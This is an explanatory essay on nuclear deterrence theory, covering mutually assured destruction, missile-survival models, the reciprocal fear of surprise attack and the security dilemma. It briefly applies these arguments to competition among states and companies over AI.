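# Deterrence and Mutually Assured Destruction as a Model for AI Arms Competition

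## How could a greater power to destroy make anyone safer?

Deterrence means preventing an act by giving whoever might commit it reason to expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. Cold War strategists built a theory of peace on this idea. They argued that two states have a very strong reason not to fight when each can destroy the other, a condition usually called mutually assured destruction (MAD). A libertarian tradition similarly argues that a population is safer when its private citizens are armed. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed from both arguments.

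Both arguments face the difficulty that the power to defend oneself is often also a power to harm others. A householder who buys a pistol to protect himself from burglars could also use it to shoot his neighbour. A state that builds missiles to deter an attack could also use them to launch one. Capabilities that can both protect and harm are called *dual-use*. The neighbour can see the pistol but not the motive for buying it, so he has some reason to feel less safe, and perhaps to buy a pistol himself. Political scientists use the term *security dilemma* for situations like this, in which the steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe.

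Deterrence comes in two kinds. *Deterrence by denial* prevents an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as a heavy lock does for bicycle theft. *Deterrence by punishment* prevents an act by threatening unacceptable harm in return, as when a bicycle's owner is known for tracking down thieves and beating them. In war, anti-aircraft guns around a city deter by denial, and bombers held ready to burn the attacker's cities deter by punishment. The puzzle of how destructive power could make anyone safer is sharpest for punishment, because a threat to punish, unlike a lock, depends on the ability to hurt someone.

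### From winning wars to averting them

Before 1945 a government could reasonably hope to defend its cities from the air. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) described a contest in which faster and higher-flying aircraft helped the attacker, while radar and shells that burst near their target helped the defence. This is now called the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, at equal effort. The atomic bomb tipped that balance heavily towards attack. Brodie pointed out that ordinary bombs could also destroy a city, but only through a long campaign by a large air force, whereas a few aircraft carrying atomic bombs could do it in one flight.

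Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, concluded that it was a weapon for aggressors. Brodie thought this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. A state that destroys its enemy's cities and loses its own some hours later has gained very little from surprise, even if it goes on to win. A good chance of retaliation, or a belief that there is one, is enough to deter an attack. The military had so far existed chiefly to win wars, but Brodie wrote, "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He did not think the bomb made war impossible. It would encourage aggression if its owner could use it without fear of a reply in kind, so the first task was to guarantee retaliation.

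By the late 1950s both superpowers had the bomb, and most commentators took that guarantee for granted. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) argued that these commentators had confused owning bombs with being able to use them after an attack. "To deter an attack," he wrote, "means being able to strike back in spite of it." An enemy would presumably open with a *first strike*, an attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be used. To deter it, a country needs a *second-strike capability*, the ability to inflict unacceptable harm after absorbing a first strike.

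The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly, even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if each bomber were at a separate site, in a shelter that could withstand anything short of being in the crater, its chance of surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. Buying more bombers was a poor remedy, because attack was so much cheaper. A missile that cost perhaps sixteen million dollars could destroy a squadron that cost perhaps half a billion over five years, if the squadron had no other protection. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour.

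Surviving the attack is also only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force has to

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents,
- survive the enemy's attack,
- receive a decision to retaliate,
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel,
- get past the enemy's air and missile defences, and
- destroy targets that may be sheltered or evacuated.

A deterrent has to meet all of its requirements, including survival and communication. The Polaris submarine, which carried missiles hidden under the sea, did very well on survival but rather badly on communication, because the enemy could jam the signals or destroy the command centres that sent them.

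Wohlstetter treated the decision to attack as a comparison of risks. The Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders expected to lose fewer than that by striking first, and feared that an American attack was coming or that revolt was spreading through their satellites, a surprise attack might look to them like the smaller risk. This is why strategists care about *crisis stability*, which means that neither side would gain an advantage by striking first in a crisis. Two air forces with their bombers parked in the open lack this stability, because whichever side waits may lose all its bombers on the ground. If both sides have submarines that nobody can find, most of the pressure to strike quickly disappears.

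A force that can strike back does not deter an enemy who doubts that its owner would use it. The enemy has reason for doubt, because retaliation cannot bring back the dead and may provoke another attack. This doubt was greatest where the United States had promised to defend another country. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, a New York research organisation, joked that President Kennedy had meant it when he called himself a Berliner, but that people would laugh if President Johnson called himself a Parisian. The joke appears in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), a review of the whole debate.

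Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, did the most to work out how anyone can make such a threat believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), he treated the power to hurt as bargaining power, which is useful while its owner holds it in reserve. He argued that a country could make its threat believable through commitment, by giving up the option of backing down and letting the other side see that it had. The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its deaths would have made it hard for any president to stay out of the war. But a commitment that nobody can withdraw may also pull the country that made it into a war nobody chose. In an article on war by accident, Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had so far been more explicit than analysts about how such a war might start.

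Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, turned these ideas into official policy. In his 1967 speech "Mutual Deterrence", he defined an *assured-destruction capability* as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, at any time, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The capability had to be real, and the enemy had to believe in it. By his count, the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of these would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. That was well beyond the standard he gave a few months later, in a passage that Boylan and colleagues quote, when he judged that the power to kill a fifth to a quarter of the population would deter.

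*Mutually assured destruction* (MAD) is the condition in which both sides have a second-strike capability, so that attacking first is suicidal. *Counterforce* weapons, which sound more humane because they are aimed at the other side's weapons and not at its cities, threaten the forces that keep the enemy from feeling a need to shoot first. Kruzel's *Is Nuclear Strategy M.A.D.?*, a piece for Harvard's student newspaper, put the resulting rule as "Killing people is good, killing weapons is bad."

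Donald Brennan, Kahn's colleague at Hudson, detested assured destruction. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), he added the word "mutual" in a 1969 *New York Times* article to mock the policy with the acronym MAD, though other accounts date the coinage to 1962. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) quotes his comparison of the policy to a scheme in which each superpower lets the other plant nuclear mines under its major cities. The logic is much the same, and Brennan thought that most citizens would revolt at the idea that this was a sensible way to provide for the common defence. He also held that no government should set up a permanent system that would deliberately exterminate millions of innocent people if it failed.

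Supporters of the doctrine, by the same report's account, replied in effect that the day would never come. Brennan was one of the report's three authors, so it is hardly neutral, but it does show that the two sides disagreed about whether deterrence could fail. The moral harm of the threat stays hypothetical only if deterrence is certain to work. If it is merely very likely to work, the number of people who would die in a failure matters a great deal, and so does anything that would reduce that number.

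### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that destructive power brings safety may mean any of the following:

1. More destructive power makes its holder safer.
2. Matched power makes a pair of rivals safer.
3. Widely spread power makes a whole society safer.

These claims are easy to confuse, because a good example of one tends to sound like support for the others. None of them implies the next, and even the modest claim that greater destructive power makes its holder safer can be false. Herbert York, a physicist who had run research at the Pentagon, wrote that American military power had grown steadily since the Second World War while American security had rapidly shrunk.

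Even if the claim about the holder is true, matched power may not make a pair of rivals safer, as the example of two feuding ranchers shows. The invented figures below give each rancher's chance of being shot dead by the other within a year.

| | Bill has no gun | Bill has a gun |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam has no gun** | Adam 1%, Bill 1% | Adam 20%, Bill 0.5% |
| **Adam has a gun** | Adam 0.5%, Bill 20% | Adam 10%, Bill 10% |

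Buying a gun halves Adam's risk whether or not Bill has one. His risk falls from 1% to 0.5% if Bill is unarmed, and from 20% to 10% if Bill is armed. The same is true for Bill. So both men buy guns, and each man's risk rises from 1% to 10%.

The 10% is high because the man who draws first lives. Wohlstetter used the gun duel of the old Westerns to describe two nuclear powers that could each wipe out the other's forces with a first strike. Even if their arsenals matched perfectly, it would be extraordinarily risky for either of them to wait. But if each rancher has a brother in the next valley who is sure to avenge him, drawing first becomes a way to get killed, and the risk to both men could well drop below the original 1%. The guns match in both cases, so the difference in safety comes from whether each side can still hit back after the first shot.

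Wohlstetter was also thinking of the Thor and Jupiter missiles, which the United States was about to station in Europe, partly to reassure its allies after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. These missiles would be so close to Soviet forces that few would be likely to survive a surprise attack, so they would add little to the power to retaliate. But they would be very useful for a first strike, and Soviet planners could not easily tell that nobody intended to use them that way. He thought that such a force, without the ability to retaliate, would tend to provoke a general war.

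Matched destructive power may well protect two rivals yet endanger a society when everyone in it has that power. If everyone in a county has a gun, the threat of revenge by a victim's brothers deters less, because the brothers may not know who fired, and some gun owners are drunk or don't much care whether they live. Nuclear deterrence was easier. Brodie could dismiss the idea that a victim might not know its attacker, partly because the world then had only two or three major powers. Wohlstetter expected more states to acquire nuclear weapons without becoming able to deter a Soviet attack, since a small country close to the Soviet Union would struggle to keep any force that could survive one. He added that merely scattering nuclear missiles more widely made an accidental war more likely.

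These claims carry over to the debate on AI. Anyone who argues that a government or company should build the most capable systems before its rivals do, for safety's sake, relies on the claim that more power makes its holder safer. The claim about pairs of rivals appears in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A looser version is the hope that fear of a shared catastrophe will restrain the race to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In that case, the feared harm would come from the technology itself, even if no enemy retaliated. The claim about whole societies supports the case for making powerful AI as widely available as possible, for instance through *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Supporters expect the many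 people who would use such tools for protection to outmatch the few who would use them to attack.

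## When do larger arsenals make war less likely?

Matched arsenals protect two rivals only if each side could still retaliate after a first strike. For two nuclear powers, the ability to retaliate depends partly on how many missiles each has. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) modelled a missile war to work out how. They concluded that an arms race or a disarming race could lead to either war or peace.

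### Counting the missiles that survive

Suppose that two states, A and B, have only missiles, and that B is considering a first strike. B will want to target A's missiles before its cities, because A may retaliate with any missile that survives. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) proved, for an earlier version of the model, that an attacker who targets both should start with the missiles and make a single switch to the cities. As the war goes on, the other side fires more of its missiles, so shots at its silos are increasingly likely to hit empty ones.

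Let *m* be the number of missiles A has and *n* the number B has. Let *k* be the number of enemy missiles that one attacking missile destroys on average, and let *R* be the number of arriving missiles that would do unacceptable harm. If a government considers ten million deaths unacceptable, and each missile that reaches a city kills 100,000 people, then *R* is 100.

If B fires everything at A's missiles, it destroys *k* × *n* of them. A deters B if the missiles A has left could still do unacceptable harm, and the same reasoning applies the other way round. In simplified form, the conditions are:

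- A deters B if *m* − *kn* ≥ *R*
- B deters A if *n* − *km* ≥ *R*

MAD requires both. The full model lets *k* and *R* differ between the sides. This matters because a government willing to accept heavier losses is harder to deter, and Wohlstetter feared that the Soviet Union was such a government. For simplicity, the invented cases below give both sides the same *k* and an *R* of 100.

| A's missiles | B's missiles | *k* | A has left if B strikes first | B has left if A strikes first | Who deters whom? |
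|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 0.5 | 75 | 75 | Neither side deters the other |
| 300 | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 150 | Each side deters the other |
| 600 | 300 | 0.5 | 450 | 0 | Only A deters B |
| 300 | 300 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | Neither side deters the other |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | Neither side deters the other |

Going from 150 missiles each to 300 makes both sides safer, and a treaty returning them to 150 would make both less safe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling judged limits on missile numbers by what would remain after an enemy's first strike. He wrote that thinking about surprise attack could lead to "a downright reversal" of the answer from more traditional ideas about disarmament.

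If only A expands its arsenal, giving it 600 missiles to B's 300, A's deterrent becomes stronger. But A could then destroy all of B's missiles, so B would no longer deter A. B would probably respond by building more, as in any security dilemma.

The arsenals don't have to be equal. If B has 300 missiles, both conditions hold as long as A has between 250 and 400. If B has 1,000, A can have anything from 600 to 1,800. On a graph of A's missiles against B's, the safe combinations form a wedge that starts at 200 missiles each and widens as the arsenals grow. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare, 1990) describes it as a "cone of stable mutual deterrence". The widening is the best argument for what critics of the arms race called overkill. Two states deep inside the cone have a margin of safety, so neither needs to panic when the other deploys a new generation of weapons.

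The tip of the wedge is at *R* / (1 − *k*) missiles each, where both conditions only just hold. If better guidance raises *k* from 0.5 to 0.8, the tip moves from 200 missiles each to 500. Two states with 300 each would fall out of the safe region even if neither had changed its arsenal, because only 60 missiles would survive a first strike. Two states with 1,000 each would still have 200 left. Intriligator and Brito argued that a race for better weapons can make a crisis less stable, but that the race for more weapons in the 1960s and 1970s had made war less likely and insured the superpowers against improvements in each other's weapons.

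Larger arsenals can provide this insurance only if *k* is less than 1. Adding the two conditions gives (1 − *k*)(*m* + *n*) ≥ 2*R*. If *k* is 1 or more, the left side is zero or negative, so no arsenals of any size can satisfy it. Each new missile then does more to help its owner disarm the enemy than to help it survive an attack by an equally large force.

*k* can exceed 1 because a missile can carry several warheads, so destroying one silo can destroy several warheads. Brito and Intriligator therefore counted warheads, and calculated *k* by multiplying the chance that an attacking warhead destroys a silo by the number of warheads inside it. With a 40% chance and three warheads in the silo, *k* is 1.2. So a state that packs more warheads into each silo adds to its firepower but also makes itself a more tempting target. Hiding missiles at sea reduces the temptation to attack. If the enemy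 can't find them at all, *k* is zero and 100 missiles are enough, however many the enemy has.

A larger arsenal makes war less likely when its missiles are hard to destroy and the other side's arsenal grows at roughly the same rate. It makes war more likely when one side gets far ahead, or when the new weapons are mainly useful for counterforce strikes, which target the other side's weapons.

The route to the safe region can also be dangerous. If both sides have 150 missiles and A reaches 300 first, A can destroy all of B's missiles until B catches up. According to Kugler and Zagare, Intriligator and Brito thought the superpowers had taken such a route, passing through a period in which neither could deter the other and another in which only the stronger could, before reaching the cone in about 1974.

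### How much depends on the threshold

The model's conclusions about disarmament depend heavily on *R*. If the prospect of ten arriving missiles would deter any sane government, the tip of the wedge moves down to 20 missiles each, and two states that cut their arsenals from 300 to 150 are still far inside it. McNamara's figures for what 400 weapons could destroy don't show how much damage was needed to deter.

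The model can't settle this question, because its thresholds are inputs. Kugler and Zagare explain that each government has two: a level of damage above which it won't start a war, and a lower level below which it will still consider one. Between them is a grey area where a government is not inclined to attack, but the other side's weapons don't reliably deter it. If the lower threshold were 50 arriving missiles, the two states with 150 missiles each would be in this grey area, with 75 survivors each. With 80 each, they would have 40 survivors each and fall below the lower threshold. With no missiles, they would fail the test for mutual deterrence completely, even though neither would have anything to fire.

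The sociologist Thomas Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, argued that the model's results depended on questionable assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack, what would deter it and what a nuclear war would be like. He worked out two sets of alternative assumptions and found that, under most of them, arms races are unlikely to bring a stable peace, and disarmament to moderate levels does not make war more likely. Intriligator and Brito (1986), in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, replied that the results of any theoretical model depend entirely on its assumptions and can change dramatically when the assumptions do. That is true, but it means that the claim that disarmament is dangerous needs separate evidence about what real governments would find unacceptable.

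Kugler and Zagare instead asked why nobody attacked during the periods outside the cone if those periods were so dangerous. One reply is that the United States was content with the world as it was, so it didn't want to attack the Soviet Union even when it could have done so safely. They thought this reply was much weaker at explaining why the Soviet Union didn't attack China. If the Soviet Union was the discontented power that America had to deter, it should have been tempted to strike China's small nuclear force during the two countries' bitter quarrel, when the United States was unlikely to come to China's rescue. They wrote that the classical model's most compelling explanation for the lack of a war was luck.

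Their own theory drops the idea of a fixed level of unacceptable damage. It assumes that leaders, with or without nuclear weapons, compare the gains and losses from fighting with those from giving way. On this view, parity can be dangerous because a challenger that has nearly caught up with the leading power can hope to win for the first time, while the leading power can still hope to stop it. Kugler and Zagare cite evidence that the world wars began under these conditions, although only half of the recorded transitions between major powers led to a major war. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) later added that Norman Angell had argued just before the First World War that war had become too costly to fight.

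This is a fair warning that the prospect of heavy losses does not guarantee peace. But the comparison with 1914 is limited, because leaders then could still hope for a short and victorious war, and a leader who is sure that 150 nuclear missiles will arrive the next day cannot. The objection is strongest when leaders lack that certainty, and in those cases it also matters what each side expects the other to do.

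### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In the cases so far, each government attacks only if it can escape retaliation. Two governments that both prefer peace can also go to war because each fears that the other will strike first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

If A has 600 missiles and B has 300, B's leaders know that a first strike by A would leave them with none. A's leaders know this too, so they may worry that B will fire while it still can. Even if neither side wants anything from the other, that worry gives A a new reason to strike, and B's leaders can work this out as well.

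In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) analysed the idea that fears compound through a "multiplier" effect. As an invented example, suppose that each side sees a 5% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and that every percentage point of fear on one side adds half a point to the chance that it will strike first out of fear. Each side's 5% then adds 2.5 points to the danger facing the other, which adds another 1.25 points in return, and so on. The additions get smaller, and the danger settles at 10%. If every point of fear adds 0.9 points instead, the danger settles at 50%. If it adds a full point or more, the danger rises until an attack is certain.

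How strongly each side responds to fear should depend on how much it would gain by striking first. If both sides keep their missiles on hidden submarines, striking first gains almost nothing, so the original 5% suspicion stays close to 5%. Crisis stability can't remove that suspicion, but it can keep each side's fear from raising the other's.

The advantage of going first also affects how a government treats warnings. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observed that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, so that nobody responds, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and provoke an inadvertent attack. More money can reduce both kinds of error, but for a given budget, a rule that makes one less likely generally makes the other more likely. A government that would lose its missiles by waiting has to lean towards believing the alarm. In the missile model, Brito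 and Intriligator allowed for the time a missile takes to arrive, which gives the victim a chance to fire before its silos are hit. Launching on warning can therefore let a government use a force that is too small to survive an attack, but only if it is willing to act on a report that might be false.

Schelling asked whether rational people who fully understood this predicament could still fall victim to it. It isn't obvious that they could, because if both sides want peace, and each knows that the other wants it, they ought to be able to refrain from attacking.

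### Why more weapons can first make peace harder

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel built a model in which rational people do fall victim to it. They started by asking why, if weapons deter, rifles seem to have the opposite effect from nuclear bombs. Many scholars credit nuclear weapons with keeping the superpowers from fighting, but there is equally wide agreement that semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

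In Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, two neighbouring groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. As long as both choose peace, they enjoy its benefits, such as trade, and face the same choice again in the next period. Once either attacks, there is a war. Four values describe what a group can expect:

- *V*, the value of lasting peace;
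- *F*, the value of a war that the group starts by surprise;
- *W*, the value of a war in which both groups attack at once; and
- *S*, the value of a war in which the group is the victim of a surprise attack.

Starting the war is better than a simultaneous attack, which is better than being the victim, so *F* > *W* > *S*.

With complete information, both groups know how much peace is worth, and each knows that the other knows. Peace can then last if *V*, the value of peace, is at least as large as *F*, the payoff from attacking a peaceful neighbour. The values of *W* and *S* make no difference, because a group that expects peace doesn't fear an attack. If both groups get more weapons, war becomes more destructive even for whoever starts it, so *F* falls and peace becomes easier to keep. This is the usual argument for deterrence, and it always holds when information is complete.

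Now suppose that each group has a very accurate estimate of what peace is worth but can't see the other's estimate. For example, two villages might each use their own reports to estimate how much trade will be worth this year. If trade is worth less than 50, attacking is better than even a secure peace, so a village with an estimate of 49 will attack. A village with an estimate of 51 would rather keep the peace, but its neighbour's estimate may be 49. If being caught off guard is bad enough, the village with 51 will attack too. A village with 53 then has to worry about a neighbour with 51, and the fear spreads to villages with higher estimates that would otherwise keep the peace.

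The fear stops spreading at the point where peace is worth the risk even if the neighbour is as likely as not to attack. At those odds, staying peaceful is worth the average of *V* and *S*, and attacking is worth the average of *F* and *W*. Peace can therefore last only if

*V* − *F* > *W* − *S*.

The left side is what a group loses by attacking a peaceful neighbour, and the right side is what it saves by attacking a neighbour that is attacking anyway. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the temptation to exploit a peaceful neighbour the predatory motive, and the wish to avoid being caught off guard the preemptive motive. They proved that the preemptive motive still matters even as the errors in the estimates shrink toward zero, as long as neither side can be quite sure what the other has concluded.

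More weapons reduce the predatory motive, as before. But they also make a surprise attack worse for its victim, which may strengthen the preemptive motive. Peace becomes harder to keep if *S* falls by more than the combined fall in *F* and *W*. In the invented example below, lasting peace is worth 100.

| Weapons on both sides | *F* | *W* | *S* | Loss from attacking a peaceful neighbour (*V* − *F*) | Saving from attacking an aggressive neighbour (*W* − *S*) | Can peace survive the uncertainty? |
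|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears | 80 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Rifles | 70 | 35 | 0 | 30 | 35 | No |
| Nuclear bombs | −480 | −490 | −500 | 580 | 10 | Yes |

With complete information, peace would be possible in all three cases, and easier to keep in each successive one. The uncertainty matters most for rifles. They make starting a war somewhat less attractive but being surprised much worse, since a village attacked in its sleep may lose everything. Nuclear war would be far worse for everyone, almost regardless of who started it.

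In their more detailed version, the economists assume that a surprise attack magnifies the attacker's weapons and shrinks the victim's. They also consider weapons whose damage rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off once little is left to destroy. As stocks grow, the victim of a surprise attack reaches the steep part first, because it faces the magnified arsenal, and this is the dangerous stage. Once stocks are large enough to devastate both sides whoever strikes first, surprise gives almost no advantage. The abstract of the published version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), describes the same pattern, in which more weapons can make peace harder before they make it easier.

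The reassuring result about nuclear weapons needs care because the economists assume much of it. They assume that war becomes worse even for the attacker as both arsenals grow, and that the gain from preemption is smallest when arsenals are very large. If a surprise attack instead destroyed all of the victim's weapons, the attacker would suffer no damage however large the arsenals were, and larger stocks would not discourage an attack. This is the same problem as a *k* above 1 in the missile model. In both models, very destructive weapons favour peace only if enough of them survive for the victim to retaliate.

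Chassang and Padró i Miquel also found that unequal arsenals can help prevent war. With complete information, inequality makes war more likely because it tempts the stronger side to attack. When each side is unsure of the other, inequality can also make both sides less inclined to attack, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side has little to gain from launching one. But the weaker side must still have enough weapons to deter an attack. In the missile example, 300 missiles were enough for B against A's 400 but not against A's 600, so in both models the weaker side's ability to do serious harm matters more than whether the arsenals are equal.

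They applied the same reasoning to peacekeepers who arrive late. If both sides fully understand their situation, the promise of a late rescue makes war more likely, because it shortens the punishment that deters an attacker. If they are unsure of each other, the promise can help, because it makes being the victim of a surprise attack less terrible. The promise works best where the first attacker's advantage would otherwise last or grow. A rescue that comes too late does more harm than good if the victim can soon retaliate effectively.

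Later theory also suggests that the relationship isn't a straight line. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) reports that making conflict more costly can raise or lower its probability. When the costs are low and the advantage of moving first is large, aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression has more reason to hold back. In an older model, from *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988), peaceful intentions on both sides don't guarantee peace unless both sides also have complete information, and an arms race is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

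### What the models leave out

The missile conditions leave out the cost of extra missiles. With *R* at 100, each side needs 200 missiles if *k* is 0.5, 1,000 if *k* is 0.9 and 10,000 if *k* is 0.99. Peace may still be possible as attack gets easier, but it becomes far more expensive. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because they can then deter attacks cheaply. In their model, states are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, partly because deterrence then takes so many weapons. A large advantage for attack makes war likely, but they expect the wars to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. That expectation is hard to apply to nuclear war, because even a quick attack could kill millions of people.

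Neither the missile conditions nor the model of the two groups includes weapons that go off by mistake. If each additional missile adds even a small risk of an accident, a larger arsenal could make deliberate war less likely but nuclear war more likely overall. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* models accidental nuclear escalation between states that also choose their conventional forces. In that model, the nuclear era is more peaceful, but the conflicts that occur may be more aggressive and decisive. Deterrence may also require larger conventional forces than it would without the nuclear risk, which would leave states worse off even if no nuclear war happens.

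The models also leave out domestic politics. Chassang and Padró i Miquel deliberately excluded leaders who gain from a war that harms their people, as well as failed bargaining and the decision to buy weapons. Brito and Intriligator separated the politicians who set the budget from the officers who choose the targets, but gave both the same objective. They also noted that the American Air Force had favoured attacks on military targets, perhaps because these suited its bombers and land-based missiles, while the Navy had favoured attacks on cities, perhaps because these suited its submarine missiles. A country might therefore acquire a destabilising counterforce arsenal because one of its armed services wanted it. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks whether a build-up is a state's best way to protect itself, since a state can also arm when it would have been safer not to.

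## Why can better defences make both sides less safe?

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis noted that people can make themselves safer without alarming anyone but criminals, for example by barring their windows or avoiding dark streets. States have fewer options like these. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could raid a rival's coast and cut the rival off from its colonies. Jervis's account of when states can escape this security dilemma explains why a shield against nuclear missiles can alarm a rival more than extra missiles would.

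### Two variables and four worlds

The offence-defence balance, one of Jervis's two variables, affects both arms races and crises. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, each side can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, so an arms race tends to die down. If waiting is also better than attacking, crises are stable too.

The other variable is whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. If they do, peaceful states can recognise one another by the forces they buy, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts buying offensive ones. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

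| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look the same** | The most dangerous world. Examples: Europe in 1914, as its leaders saw it; two nuclear powers that rely on vulnerable missiles with several warheads each | Arming alarms others, but most states can still be safe. Examples: most of history, when mobile armies supplemented fortresses; two nuclear powers that rely on well-protected missiles with one warhead each |
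| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay. Example: two nuclear powers that rely on missile submarines, when each side is good at hunting submarines | The safest world. Examples: Europe in 1914, if its leaders had understood their weapons; two nuclear powers that rely on missile submarines nobody can find |

In the missile model, attack has the advantage when *k*, the number of enemy missiles that one attacking missile destroys, is above 1.

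Europe in 1914 appears twice because its leaders misjudged their own weapons. Prussia had won its wars under Bismarck quickly and with limited losses, so Europe's leaders expected the next war to be short, and each side thought whoever mobilised first would gain a decisive lead. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory.

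The navies of the same countries behaved differently that summer. Everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made it hopeless to attack a fleet in port, so each navy prepared to defend itself and added nothing to the pressure to strike first. This contrast is good evidence that beliefs about the balance matter, because the governments and the crisis were the same. But it is only one case, and Jervis admitted that his theory could not easily explain how the European powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.

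### Do weapons sort into offensive and defensive?

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". History offers many examples of defences that helped a country attack or threaten others. Anti-aircraft missiles have to wait for enemy planes to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles covering the battlefield. In 1936, the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer march in. Although the forts could not be used to attack anyone, they would free Germany to threaten its other neighbours.

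Jervis agreed that no clean definition exists, but thought a comparison was often enough. A state with only forts, fixed guns and a small army could not be much of a threat. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which made an invasion in either direction harder to supply.

Tanks are a harder case, because French tanks, if used well, could have stopped the German invasion of 1940. Jervis asked whether each side would still have wanted tanks if the other had none. Germany would have, because it had no other way to break through the French lines, but France would not have needed them. Most governments at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly valuable for an attack.

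Numbers and geography can also make forces defensive, even when their weapons could be used for either attack or defence. In the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This left Japan's fleet too small to defeat the American fleet far from Japan, and the American fleet without protected bases near Japan from which to attack.

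Some exceptions that Jervis listed himself weaken his argument more than Madariaga's remark does. A peaceful state may buy offensive weapons because defence is too expensive, because it expects to have to recapture lost territory, or because it has promised to attack if someone invades an ally. Its neighbours may correctly recognise the weapons as offensive and still misjudge why it wants them.

### How a shield can threaten

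Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". When neither side can protect its cities, a missile that can only destroy cities is defensive in effect, because using it first would be suicidal. A state that could protect its own population would be free to threaten or attack, which is why Jervis wrote that, in the context of deterrence, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense."

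Suppose again that A and B have 300 missiles each and that *k* is 0.5, so a first strike leaves its victim with 150, more than the 100 needed to deter. If both sides now build interceptors that stop 60% of the missiles aimed at their cities, only 60 of the 150 will arrive, too few for either side to deter the other. Each side would then need 250 surviving missiles to get 100 through, and so 500 to begin with.

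If interceptors stop a share *d* of the retaliation, each side needs *R* / ((1 − *k*)(1 − *d*)) missiles. At 90% interception, that is 2,000 each. The table shows what happens when only one side has a shield, and when the shields protect missile silos but not cities.

| Situation | A's missiles that reach B if B strikes first | B's missiles that reach A if A strikes first | Who deters whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
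| 300 missiles each, no shields | 150 | 150 | Each side deters the other |
| 300 each, both shield their cities | 60 | 60 | Neither side deters the other |
| 300 each, only A shields its cities | 150 | 60 | Only A deters B |
| A has 300 and shields its cities; B builds up to 400 | 100 | 100 | Each side deters the other, with nothing to spare |
| 300 each, both shield only their silos | 240 | 240 | Each side deters the other |

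If only A builds a shield, B has to expand its arsenal to 400 missiles to restore its deterrent. But B could also use those missiles to attack A's silos, which would cut the number A could retaliate with from 150 to 100. After A has paid for a shield and B for 100 more missiles, both have lost their margin of safety. If A's shield stopped 70% of incoming missiles, B would need 484 to restore its deterrent. That would destroy A's deterrent, because A would have only 58 missiles left after a first strike.

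A shield around the silos has the opposite effect. If it stops 60% of the attacking missiles, *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and each side needs only 125 missiles for mutual deterrence. Jervis noted that some supporters of arms control therefore opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile fields.

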